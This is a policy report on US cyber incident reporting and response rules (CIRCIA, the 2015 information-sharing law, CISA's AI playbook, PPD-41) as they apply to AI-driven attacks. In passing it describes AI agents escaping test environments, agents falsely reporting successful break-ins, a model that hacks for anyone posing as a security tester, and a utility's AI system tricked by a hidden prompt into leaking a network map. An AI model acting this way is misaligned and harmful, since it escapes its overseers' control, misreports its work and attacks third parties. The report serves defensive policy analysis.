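Nothing in the draft's list of required contents concerns AI. A company might mention AI when describing the attackers' methods, but it wouldn't have to answer a question about AI.

CISA could add one fairly easily. The draft requires companies to provide any other information requested on the online form, so CISA could change the form without rewriting the rule. Congress also exempted the reporting programme from the usual clearance process for federal forms.

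A yes-or-no question about whether AI ran the attack would produce a lot of guesses, because victims often can't tell from their logs. It would be more useful to ask them what made them suspect AI, whether they saw connections from a known ARTEX server, and whether they have contacted an AI developer.

The draft would already require companies to report how long they suspect the intruders had access before detection, along with a timeline of the affected systems' communications. CISA could compare these across victims and look for the speed and repetition that suggest AI agents, even if no single victim had recognised them.

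Under the draft, the method of attack would also generally not affect whether a company must report an incident. Congress told CISA to consider the "sophistication or novelty" of attackers' tactics when deciding which incidents companies must report, but CISA chose not to use this to narrow the definition. A rule limited to novel attacks would have left many AI-driven attacks unreported. It might have missed most of what ARTEX did, because ARTEX's individual techniques are old.

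The same approach works when an AI system is the target. The electric utility whose AI system followed a hidden instruction and sent out a map of the network would have to report the loss if it was substantial, just as if a person had stolen the map. But the utility could report the loss only after noticing it.

### Many small intrusions

AI agents make it easy to attack many small organisations at once. The draft is weaker on such attacks because it tests the harm to each covered entity separately, whereas PPD-41 lets officials count related incidents together when they judge how serious an attack is.

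If AI agents broke into fifty small medical practices in one night and copied a few hundred patient records from each, the combined theft would be serious, but CISA might receive two or three reports, or none. Most of the practices would probably be too small to meet the rule's size test, and any that the rule did cover might decide that their own loss wasn't substantial.

It would probably receive more reports if the agents had entered all fifty through one supplier. For that kind of attack, unauthorised access is enough to trigger reporting, however little damage it does. CISA explains that such attacks can cause national harm even when their effect on many individual victims is minor. Congress had in mind cases such as the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's legitimate updates.

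The ConnectWise attacks would probably meet this test, because the attackers reached the customers through a supplier's backup service. Customers that were covered entities would have had to report the access even if the attackers took nothing. Customers whose accounts the attackers failed to enter would have had nothing to report.

That would leave CISA with incomplete information. Failed attempts can show which organisations an attacker wants to reach, but there are far too many to require a report on each. To learn how large a campaign is, CISA will still need voluntary reports and help from companies such as Microsoft that can see many victims at once.

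### AI developers and cloud companies as victims

The draft has no category for AI developers, but it would probably cover the large ones. Those that count as part of the information technology sector would be covered because they exceed the small-business limit. If CISA dropped the size test, they would probably still be covered if they supplied the federal government or sold software with direct or privileged access to computing resources. An AI agent that runs commands on a customer's computer seems to fit that description. Large cloud companies would be covered under the same criteria.

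If someone stole the files that make up an advanced AI model, its developer would probably have to report the theft. The developer would not have to report merely because a customer used the model to steal from a hospital billing company, since the harm occurred on the billing company's systems. Whether a developer must report harm done by its own agent depends on other laws.

It is less clear whether smaller AI companies must report incidents. In February, CISA asked, among other things, how the definition of a covered entity should treat open-source software and code repositories. The answer could decide whether companies like Hugging Face, which hosts code as well as AI models, have to report a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents.

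### Why the rule is late

CISA's proposal drew hundreds of comments, and the agency has repeatedly postponed the final rule. In August 2025, two months before the legal deadline, the government announced that it would come by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA then planned public town halls for March and April 2026. SC Media reports that a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security caused scheduling problems, and CISA held the meetings in June. In July the government set a new target of September.

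The White House budget office began its review on October 1. The review can take up to 90 days, according to Fein and colleagues, so it could run until about December 30. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the office has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, but Mascellino found this one still pending after almost six weeks.

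Publishing the final rule won't necessarily create an immediate duty to report, because Congress left the starting dates to be set in the rule. In any case, the rule will come too late for the attacks of September to November 2026.

### Duplicate reports and early warning

Companies object that they will have to report the same incident several times. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in effect when CISA wrote the draft, and every state has its own data breach law. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility can have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

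Congress allowed a company to skip the CISA report if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But the draft rule didn't name any existing requirement that would qualify, according to Fein and colleagues. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

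The companies are right. One report that reaches every agency would give CISA the same information and leave the victim more time to deal with the attack. Once the rule takes effect, federal law will require other federal agencies to send CISA any incident report within 24 hours of receiving it, so the government will need a system for sharing reports anyway.

Companies also complain that CISA will receive too many reports of little value. CISA estimated that it would get 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, an average of about 19,000 a year, or more than fifty a day. The rate once reporting begins would be higher, because the period includes years before then. CISA made the estimate before the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 and has since been short of staff.

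CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over those years, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. Industry's share is about $4,400 per covered entity over the whole period, and the largest part of that is the cost of becoming familiar with the rule. The average organisation would file less than one report. This burden is modest for a bank but may not be for a small water utility.

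In return, CISA could warn organisations that the attackers haven't reached yet. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in a prepared statement reported by Mascellino that "one organization's detection is another's protection". A stolen password at one company may look trivial until CISA receives four similar reports in a day and finds the same internet address in all of them.

AI-driven attacks strengthen the case against raising the reporting threshold, because a large campaign may first appear as several small incidents. If CISA raises the threshold to reduce its workload, it may miss the reports that would have revealed the campaign. It would do better to keep the threshold but ask for less in the first report and accept reports that companies have already sent elsewhere. CISA also needs enough staff to read reports promptly, because it can't use them to warn anyone while they sit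 unopened.

Some participants in the June meetings also warned that CISA would be collecting details of companies' networks, defences and unfixed weaknesses in one place, creating an attractive target for attackers. The law requires CISA to protect the reports at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, the middle of three levels. CISA has confirmed AI-assisted incidents at federal civilian agencies, so companies have reason to ask whether that standard is enough. Fein and colleagues think CISA may be willing to narrow what the reports must contain.

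### The White House meeting on AI-powered attacks

While the budget office was reviewing the rule, advisers on President Trump's AI task force met on November 12, 2026, to discuss how to get more reports of AI attacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

One idea was to let critical infrastructure companies report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Finishing the CIRCIA rule would achieve part of this, because CIRCIA already contains protections for companies that report incidents. But it wouldn't cover a dangerous weakness that no one has exploited yet, because CIRCIA doesn't require a report until an incident has caused actual harm.

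The task force also heard about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CIRCIA is less useful for developer reporting because it requires victims to report. Constantin describes a series of incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments, and writes that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed them weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A victim can't report an AI agent it hasn't noticed, so in cases like these the developer may be the only one able to give a warning in time.

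## Sharing information between government and industry

An AI developer that finds a customer attacking other people's computers can usually choose whether to tell the government. If it decides to, CISA's voluntary AI playbook sets out what to send. The 2015 information-sharing law, which is due to expire on December 11, protects the company from lawsuits over much of what it sends.

### What CISA asks for in the AI playbook

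CISA wrote the playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a forum it set up in 2021 to plan for attacks and share information with companies. Other federal agencies, foreign governments and technology companies contributed, partly through two exercises in 2024. The playbook is intended for people who investigate incidents.

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident narrowly, as an event that unlawfully endangers an AI system, another system that the AI system enables or created, or the information on either. This definition covers the attack on the electric utility's AI system. It fits poorly when a gang rents a commercial model to rob a hospital billing company, because the model is working normally and the endangered computers belong to the billing company.

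The gap probably does little harm, because the theft is still an ordinary cyber incident and CISA accepts reports of those. But a developer reporting an attack carried out by AI should volunteer some facts that matter less when AI is the target, such as whether the developer has closed the attacker's account.

Even before an incident, CISA wants companies to share malicious activity they have noticed, trends, their own assessments, and advance copies of reports they are about to publish. A developer might tell CISA that several accounts have asked its model about the same brand of industrial controller, although nobody has broken into anything yet. Advance copies could also help, because Anthropic didn't publish its account of the September 2025 espionage campaign until November, and a company that wasn't among the known targets could have waited weeks to learn what to look for.

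The playbook has a checklist for incidents that have already begun. It covers what happened, how the company found out, which AI systems are involved, what methods the attackers used, what technical traces they left, who is affected, and what the company has done so far.

The sender also marks how far the information may travel, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use worldwide:

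- RED: only the people who receive it directly
- AMBER+STRICT: the recipient's own organisation
- AMBER: the recipient's organisation and those of its clients that need to know
- GREEN: the wider community, such as all water utilities, but not the public
- CLEAR: anyone

These labels have no legal force of their own, and senders rely on recipients to respect them. They can also slow warnings. If a developer marks its whole report RED at midnight, CISA has to find someone at the company who can relax the marking before alerting other utilities. The developer would do better to send two documents, one with the attackers' internet addresses, marked GREEN or CLEAR, and one with the customer's name, marked RED.

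CISA commits to checking the information it receives, combining it with information from elsewhere, and passing it to other agencies and partners as its marking allows. It can then notify organisations at risk, publish advisories and work with companies against the attackers' servers. The playbook sets no deadline for any of this. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to a lack of staff and money. A company therefore can't assume that reporting an incident quickly will lead to a prompt warning.

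### Filling in the checklist for one case

Suppose an AI developer's monitoring system flags a business customer's account at 7 p.m. on a Friday. Since Wednesday, the customer's AI agents have been trying to log in to eleven electric and water utilities. The customer told the agents it had permission to test the utilities' security. The agents have got into two of the utilities, according to transcripts of their instructions, commands and results.

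The developer could answer much of the checklist by 10 p.m.

| Subject | What the developer can report in the first hours | What it can't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | One account directed agents at eleven utilities, starting on Wednesday | Whether the same customer is using other accounts |
| Discovery | The monitoring system flagged repeated login attempts | Whether any utility has noticed |
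| AI system | The model's version and the tools the agents could use | Whether the customer is also running another company's model, or one it downloaded |
| Methods and traces | The agents' commands, and the internet addresses, passwords and software flaws they used | Where the customer got the passwords |
| Targets | The targets' internet addresses, and the names of most of the utilities | Whether the agents really got into two of them |
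| Harm | The files the agents say they copied | Whether they could reach the equipment that controls power or water |
| Attacker | The account holder's name, payment details and login history | Whether those details are genuine, and whether the customer had permission |
| Response | The developer has saved the records and closed the account | Whether the attackers left themselves another way in |

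The utilities have many of the missing answers. Their logs would show whether the two break-ins were real, and their managers would know whether they had hired anyone to test their security. The developer should therefore call both utilities before trying to complete the form. If it can't find the right person to call on a Friday night, CISA may be able to.

The developer should send the claim about the two break-ins without waiting for confirmation, and mark it as unconfirmed. Anthropic's case showed that agents can report successes that never happened, but a utility could lose control of a pumping station if it ignores a warning, which is worse than spending an evening on a needless check.

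The developer also has to decide when to close the account. Leaving it open might reveal more targets or help the FBI identify the customer. But the agents would keep working in the meantime, and the developer can't see how close they are to reaching the equipment. It should save the records and then shut the agents off, unless it has already confirmed that the utilities agreed to the test.

### What the 2015 law protects

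The law lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or with other companies. An indicator, such as an internet address that attackers are using, describes or identifies a threat. A defensive measure, such as a rule that blocks the address, counters a threat. The law also authorises companies to monitor their systems and operate defensive measures, according to the law firm Hunton.

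The law protects a company from being sued merely for sharing an indicator, provided the company meets certain conditions. One condition that is easy to miss in a hurry is that information sent to the federal government generally has to go through the channel that CISA runs for Homeland Security. If the developer emails its evidence only to the FBI, it has acted lawfully but may have lost this protection. If it sends the indicators to CISA first, the protection also covers later discussions with the FBI about the same threat.

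The law has other safeguards similar to those for mandatory reports to CISA. Inside Privacy notes that shared indicators are exempt from freedom of information requests and that sharing them doesn't waive legal privilege. Regulators can't use the indicators to take action against a company's lawful activities. Federal officials can use them only for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, including preventing deaths and prosecuting identity theft or espionage.

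Competitors can also exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. Two AI developers could compare the addresses and prompts behind a suspicious account and work out that one group is using both their models. They couldn't use the conversation to discuss prices, swap customer lists or organise a boycott. To be safe, each developer should decide for itself whether to ban the customer.

In return for these protections, a company sharing an indicator must first remove any personal information that it knows is there and that isn't directly related to the threat. If the agents had copied a utility's billing records into their transcripts, the developer would have to remove the householders' names, but it could keep the name the attacker used on the account if that helped to identify the threat.

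The protection covers only the act of sharing. A utility could still sue the developer for letting its model be used in the attack, but it couldn't base the lawsuit on the developer's warning to CISA.

### Whether prompts, transcripts and model behaviour count

Congress defined a threat indicator broadly in 2015, though it had things like internet addresses and malicious software in mind. The U.S. Code (2024) covers information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident causes. It also covers any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing that attribute.

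A prompt that directs AI agents to break into a utility describes a method of attack, so it should qualify. So should the hidden prompt that tricked the electric utility's AI system. The definition specifically includes methods of fooling a legitimate user into helping an attacker, but it isn't clear that an AI system is a "user". The company could instead rely on the broader wording about defeating a security control.

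**Agent transcripts.** A transcript is harder to share because only part of it may be "necessary". The commands that the agents ran against the utilities probably qualify, but the same customer's request for a draft letter to a landlord doesn't. A team of agents could fill thousands of pages in a few days, so the developer will need software to pick out the relevant parts, and the software may miss some personal information. The law requires a company to remove only what it knows, at the time of sharing, to be personal and unrelated, so the company shouldn't lose the protection over an honest mistake.

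Sending transcripts may also violate the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when certain companies can give the government the contents of their customers' messages. It is unsettled whether the Act applies to conversations with an AI model. Even if it does, a developer could send the parts of a transcript that qualify as indicators, because the 2015 law permits sharing them "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It might be able to send the rest only if the FBI had a warrant or an emergency threatened someone's life.

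**Model behaviour.** Suppose the developer discovers that its model will attack almost anyone if the customer claims to be a security tester. That weakness in the model's safeguards is arguably a security vulnerability, because it helps attackers get past a control meant to protect other people's systems. The case of the retailer's agent that guessed a supplier's password is easier to classify as a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2020) defines that term as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its information, and doesn't require a person to take the action.

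But some behaviour that worries AI developers would fall outside the definition. If a model lied to its testers without trying to get into any system, the lie would not count as a threat. The definition also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. A distillation attack may do only that, which helps explain why Daniel wants Congress to name such attacks in the definition.

The law covers most of what the developer would need to send on that Friday night. But its general wording was written before such agents existed, and the developer's lawyers might take until Monday to work out how it applies. CISA could shorten the delay without waiting for Congress by publishing examples of prompts and transcript extracts that it regards as indicators. Courts wouldn't have to agree with CISA, but lawyers would have guidance to rely on.

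### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year life and has since let it run out twice.

| Dates | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 11, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under the bill that ended the shutdown |
| January 31 to February 2, 2026 | Lapsed again |
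| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a spending act |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that shared information during the lapses therefore got their protection back, though they couldn't have known at the time that they would. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised companies to keep reviewing how they shared information, even after the November extension.

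Sharing would remain legal after a third lapse, and CISA would stay open. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the agency's core powers come from a different statute, though a lapse could severely limit its information sharing. Information that companies shared before the expiry would keep its protection.

Evidence is mixed on how much harm the uncertainty has done. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, although the law's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. His members already share information routinely, so they may be the companies least likely to stop.

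AI developers may have more to lose from a lapse in the 2015 law than the average member of such a group. Sharing a list of hostile internet addresses carries little legal risk with or without the law, but sharing a customer's conversations is riskier, because without the law a company would have to decide whether the 1986 act forbids it. Its lawyers could reasonably advise waiting for a warrant, and the agents could keep operating from somewhere else in the meantime.

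Renewal has wide support but is stuck in the Senate. Starks (2026) reported on November 2, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for homeland security, will support a long extension only if Congress also limits how the government deals with social media companies. He says CISA's past work on online disinformation threatened free speech, which the Biden administration denied.

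Paul objects mainly to the agency, not the law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the two, which share the initials CISA. The Trump administration shares many of Paul's complaints about the agency but has asked for a straightforward extension of the law.

Congress still hadn't acted on the information-sharing law by November 23, 18 days before the deadline, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It could renew the law through the defence bill, but Starks notes that this bill sometimes doesn't pass until the start of the next year. Another short extension would avoid a lapse. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the existing text, to give Congress time to update it for AI.

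### Finding the flaws before attackers do

The playbook and the 2015 law mostly help people share information about attackers. Since mid-2025, the government and AI developers have put more effort into sharing information about software flaws and powerful models, hoping to prevent attacks.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Industries such as electricity, water and finance already have such centres, through which member companies warn one another. The AI centre would share information about threats to AI security across all critical infrastructure sectors. It could also give AI developers a regular place to compare suspicious accounts, which the existing centres don't offer because they are organised by industry.

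Anthropic took a different approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. CNN's Hadas Gold reports that "some AI companies" had held off releasing their most advanced models widely.

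SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities by early June. To fix each one, someone has to write an update and every affected organisation has to install it. A small water company gains nothing from Microsoft's early access until it updates its own machines, and a published update can show attackers where the flaw was.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which AI developers can give the government this kind of early access to their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers and officials would then choose "trusted partners" to use the models for defence.

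The order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. CSIS described this as a 30-day review before release, which makes it sound stricter than it is. The order doesn't let officials approve or block the model, and it expressly rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a licensing system. It also told CISA to issue new directives to federal agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools.

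With early access to a model, responders could learn what it can do before they face it in an attack. But early access depends on developers who want to cooperate with the federal government. Attackers can instead use open-weight models, and Chinese developers of such models are unlikely to give the National Security Agency early access.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to collect reports of flaws, verify them, decide which matter most, coordinate repairs, and keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans of the same software. In an announcement involving Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in reports.

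Sorting vulnerability reports could be the most useful part of the clearinghouse's work. If AI models find flaws faster than people can fix them, a utility with two technicians needs to know which three flaws to fix this week. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold the project but that it could help organisations set priorities.

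Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protecting the data is urgent because a list of serious, unfixed flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

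In the utilities case, the developer might have to deal with several of these bodies. A previously unknown flaw that the agents had exploited would go to Gold Eagle and the attackers' addresses to CISA, while the FBI would want the customer's identity. A company shouldn't have to work out which body needs which information during an attack. CISA could take the whole report and pass each part to the right body, which would also fit the route that the 2015 law protects.

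### When a company has something to hide

All of these arrangements depend on companies choosing to take part. In *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Doc McConnell of the software security company Finite State calls this a bet that voluntary sharing is the best model for collective security. Critics point out that companies have less reason to share information when they have more to hide.

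In the utilities case, the developer caught a customer breaking its rules, and a prompt warning would make it look responsible. It would be in a harder position if its monitoring system had flagged the account three weeks earlier and nobody had read the alert, or if no customer was involved and its own agents had escaped from a test. A report would then be evidence of the developer's own failure, which could bring lawsuits, lost customers and attention from Congress. The 2015 law protects the act of sharing but not the company's reputation.

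Constantin described escaped agents that were disclosed late, which gives this objection some weight. Gold Eagle may have a similar problem. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that getting industry to participate could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

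Defenders of voluntary sharing reply that compulsion would make companies less candid. An engineer who trusts her contact at CISA might send him raw transcripts within the hour, along with a guess about what the agents will try next. If the law required the report, the company's lawyers would probably take over, remove the guess in case it was wrong, and send the minimum on the last permitted day. A company that must report whatever it finds may also investigate less thoroughly. *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, a CyberScoop piece by a former Homeland Security official, makes the related point that the playbook will work only if the participants trust one another.

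This reply is convincing about the details of an incident, which no law can force people to volunteer. It is much less convincing about reporting that an incident happened at all. A legal duty to report would not make a company less candid if it would otherwise have kept quiet, and even a grudging two-line notice would be enough for CISA to start asking questions.

Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines in the United States must report accidents to federal investigators, while pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes and near misses to a separate programme run by NASA. An equivalent for AI would require developers to promptly send CISA a short notice when their models or agents have broken into someone else's systems. Sharing transcripts and engineers' guesses would stay voluntary, protected by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This arrangement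 would work only if Congress stopped letting the law expire.

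## Deciding who leads the response

Suppose CISA receives the AI developer's report about the eleven utilities at 10 p.m. that Friday. The FBI will want to identify the customer behind the agents. The Department of Energy will want to know whether the power could fail, and the Environmental Protection Agency will ask the same about drinking water. By midnight, officials from four agencies could be phoning the same two control rooms.

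PPD-41, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), is supposed to settle which agencies do what in a cyber incident. President Obama issued it on July 26, 2016, and agencies still work from it.

### When an incident counts as significant

PPD-41 applies a few general rules to every cyber incident and reserves its special arrangements for significant ones. An incident, or a group of related incidents taken together, is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security interests, foreign relations or economy, or to the American public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety.

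Officials therefore don't have to wait for harm to happen. An ordinary cyber incident can also be an event that only "imminently" endangers a system, or a vulnerability nobody has exploited yet. If an AI model found an exploitable flaw in software that most banks use, officials could treat the flaw as an incident, and as a significant one if the likely harm was great enough.

The test is simpler for federal agencies, because any breach that counts as a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act is automatically significant under PPD-41. The White House budget office defines "major", and its guidance has long included the theft of personal information about 100,000 or more people. If AI agents copied that many taxpayers' records from a federal agency, officials wouldn't have to debate the effect on national interests, but they would if the agents copied as many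 patients' records from a hospital billing company.

### The severity scale

The White House published a severity scale from 0 to 5 alongside PPD-41 so that agencies would describe an attack in the same terms. Incidents at level 3 or above are significant. The examples here are illustrations, not official ratings.

| Level | Official meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | AI agents scan a utility's website and find nothing |
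| 1, low | Unlikely to affect national interests or the public | A retailer's agent guesses a password and reads a few of a supplier's orders |
| 2, medium | May affect them | A gang steals patient records from one billing company |
| 3, high | Likely to have a demonstrable effect | Agents lock the billing systems that dozens of hospitals depend on |
| 4, severe | Likely to have a significant effect | Agents stop fuel deliveries to several states for a week |
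| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives | Power fails across several regions and won't restart |

Ratings on the official chart also depend on how far the attackers have got and what they intend to do, such as steal information or cause physical damage. Intent helps predict what a foreign spy service will do, but it is a poor guide to an AI agent's actions, because an agent told only to test a utility's security could still shut off a pump by mistake. Officials should therefore rate an AI agent's attack by what the agent can reach.

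In the utilities case, officials know at 10 p.m. of two possible break-ins and no damage, which looks like level 2. If the AI agents can reach the equipment that controls the water, the incident should be rated at least level 3. The agents could get that far while officials are still debating the rating, so officials should call in the people they would need at level 3 without waiting to agree on it.

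### Four jobs at the same time

PPD-41 splits the response into "lines of effort" that run side by side.

The FBI leads threat response, which includes investigating the attackers and searching for other victims. CISA leads asset response. It helps victims protect and repair their systems, warns others with the same weakness, and works out how a failure might spread, for example from a power company to a hospital. (The directive names an older Homeland Security centre, whose work CISA took over when Congress created the agency in 2018.) The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes identifying what the agencies don't yet know about the attackers.

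The victim has the fourth job, which is to keep its organisation running and deal with customers, lawyers and reporters. If the victim is private, the government mostly leaves this job to it, though the sector agency tries to find out how the attack might affect the business.

A victim needs to call only one federal agency, because whichever agency hears of an incident first must rapidly notify the others. But the FBI and CISA may then disagree about what the victim should do. Suppose AI agents are still inside a water utility's server. The FBI might ask the utility to leave the server running for an hour to trace the connection, while CISA might want it disconnected at once. PPD-41 directs responders to balance the investigation against public safety and the victim's need to recover, but it has no rule for whose request takes priority.

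The utility owns the server and can decide for itself, but it will decide better if the FBI and CISA have agreed on their advice beforehand. When AI agents may be close to equipment that can hurt people, the advice should be to disconnect the server.

### What a Cyber Unified Coordination Group can do

In a significant incident, the main way for agencies to work together is a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Several people can call one into being:

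- the National Security Council's committee of cabinet members, or its committee of their deputies;
- the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials that handles cyber policy;
- any two agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group, if they ask for one.

The FBI and Homeland Security are both regular members, so they could start a group with a phone call. PPD-41 also requires a group, even if no one asks for one, when a significant incident affects a company on Homeland Security's confidential list. The list covers companies where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

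The three lead agencies normally sit on the group, along with the sector agency for any industry that the attack affects. In the utilities case, those would be the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The group can also invite states, foreign governments and companies, so it could include the AI developer.

AI has no sector agency of its own, so it has no obvious representative. Homeland Security would probably represent AI developers as part of the information technology sector, while also leading asset response through CISA. The Commerce Department, whose standards institute works on AI security, sits on the Cyber Response Group but would need an invitation to join a coordination group.

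The group makes sure the right agencies are involved, plans the response, shares information among its members and keeps their public statements consistent. If the attack has physical effects, such as a blackout, the group joins the officials managing those effects. It dissolves when the agencies no longer need the extra coordination.

The Cyber Unified Coordination Group can't command its members. Under Presidential Policy Directive 41, the group is meant "not to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. For example, if the group wants six Energy Department engineers at a utility by morning and the department says it can spare two, the group can argue or take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group, but it can't order the department to send the other four.

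### The national plan and its unfinished revision

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan describes how federal agencies, states and companies are meant to work together under PPD-41. The current version dates from December 2016, before CISA or the post of National Cyber Director existed.

CISA (2023) expected to publish a revised plan by the end of 2024 but had only a draft by then. It released the draft, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), on December 16 and described it as "pre-decisional", meaning that the government hadn't adopted it. CISA (2024) first gave the public until January 15, 2025 to comment, then extended the deadline to February 14.

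The 42-page draft sets out how agencies would coordinate and who would make the main decisions, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. It keeps the four lines of effort. SecurityWeek reports that it separates a detection phase, in which officials work out whether an incident is significant, from a response phase, in which they contain the attack and remove the attackers.

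That order of events suits an intrusion that lasts months, but when an attack takes only an afternoon, the response has to begin while officials are still deciding how serious the attack is.

CISA does not appear to have published a final version. Officials could use the draft as a guide, but an agency that disagreed with part of it could fairly reply that nobody had approved it. CISA also planned further documents on more specific problems, and an AI-driven attack would be a good subject for one.

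### SolarWinds, Exchange and the telephone companies

The government has publicly used a coordination group for three large Chinese or Russian spying campaigns.

The first was the SolarWinds attack, which the security company FireEye discovered in December 2020. On December 16, three days after the discovery became public, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that they had formed a group. About 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, had received a malicious update. The attackers, who had been active for most of the year, had gone further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of nine federal agencies. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

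Before that group had finished, Microsoft disclosed on March 2, 2021 that Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Other attackers quickly joined in, and tens of thousands of organisations were at risk. The White House convened a second group, the first to include private companies. Microsoft produced a tool that let small organisations apply a temporary fix with one click. The White House credited the tool partly to the companies' involvement. Officials wound down both groups in April.

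The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the two responses in January 2022. Agencies told it that working with companies and having one central place for discussion had helped. But sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and investigators lacked evidence because agencies had kept different amounts of data.

In October 2024 the government formed a third group, after discovering that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The hackers collected call records in bulk and listened to some calls by people in politics and government. By the end of December the White House had counted nine victim companies, and officials said they couldn't predict when the companies would get all the hackers out.

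The public knows little about how well the third group worked. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, was investigating the intrusions when Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

In all three cases, the hackers had been inside the victims' systems for weeks or months before the group first met. A group that forms three days after a discovery can do a lot about a long spying campaign, because the victims still have to find and remove the intruders. The same group would be too late to stop AI agents that steal what they want in an afternoon, though it could still help later victims.

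### No known group in autumn 2026

There appears to be no public record of a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. One may have met privately, since PPD-41 doesn't require an announcement. The 2024 group became known through press reports.

Some of the autumn's attacks probably met the test for a significant incident. Several federal departments disclosed breaches, and any breach an agency classed as "major" was automatically significant. The incidents CISA has confirmed could also easily add up to demonstrable harm.

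If officials didn't form a group, they may have thought that none of the attacks was serious enough, or that they could manage through ordinary meetings. Congress should ask which it was. A House subcommittee will hold a hearing on December 10 on readiness for a major incident, but the four witnesses listed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* all come from outside the government and may not know the reason.

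### Whether attacks with the same tool are "related"

Officials might also have hesitated because the attacks came from different groups. The groups using ARTEX include criminals and hackers working for rival governments. PPD-41 lets officials add up the harm from "related" incidents but doesn't define "related."

On a narrow reading, incidents are related only if the same attackers are behind them. Attacks by a North Korean group and a criminal gang would be unrelated even if both used the same tool. The FBI would need to investigate the two groups separately, and might learn little about one from the other.

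The Exchange response supports a broader reading. The security company ESET found at least ten hacking groups exploiting the same Exchange flaws, and the government still used one coordination group. That made sense because every victim needed the same repair.

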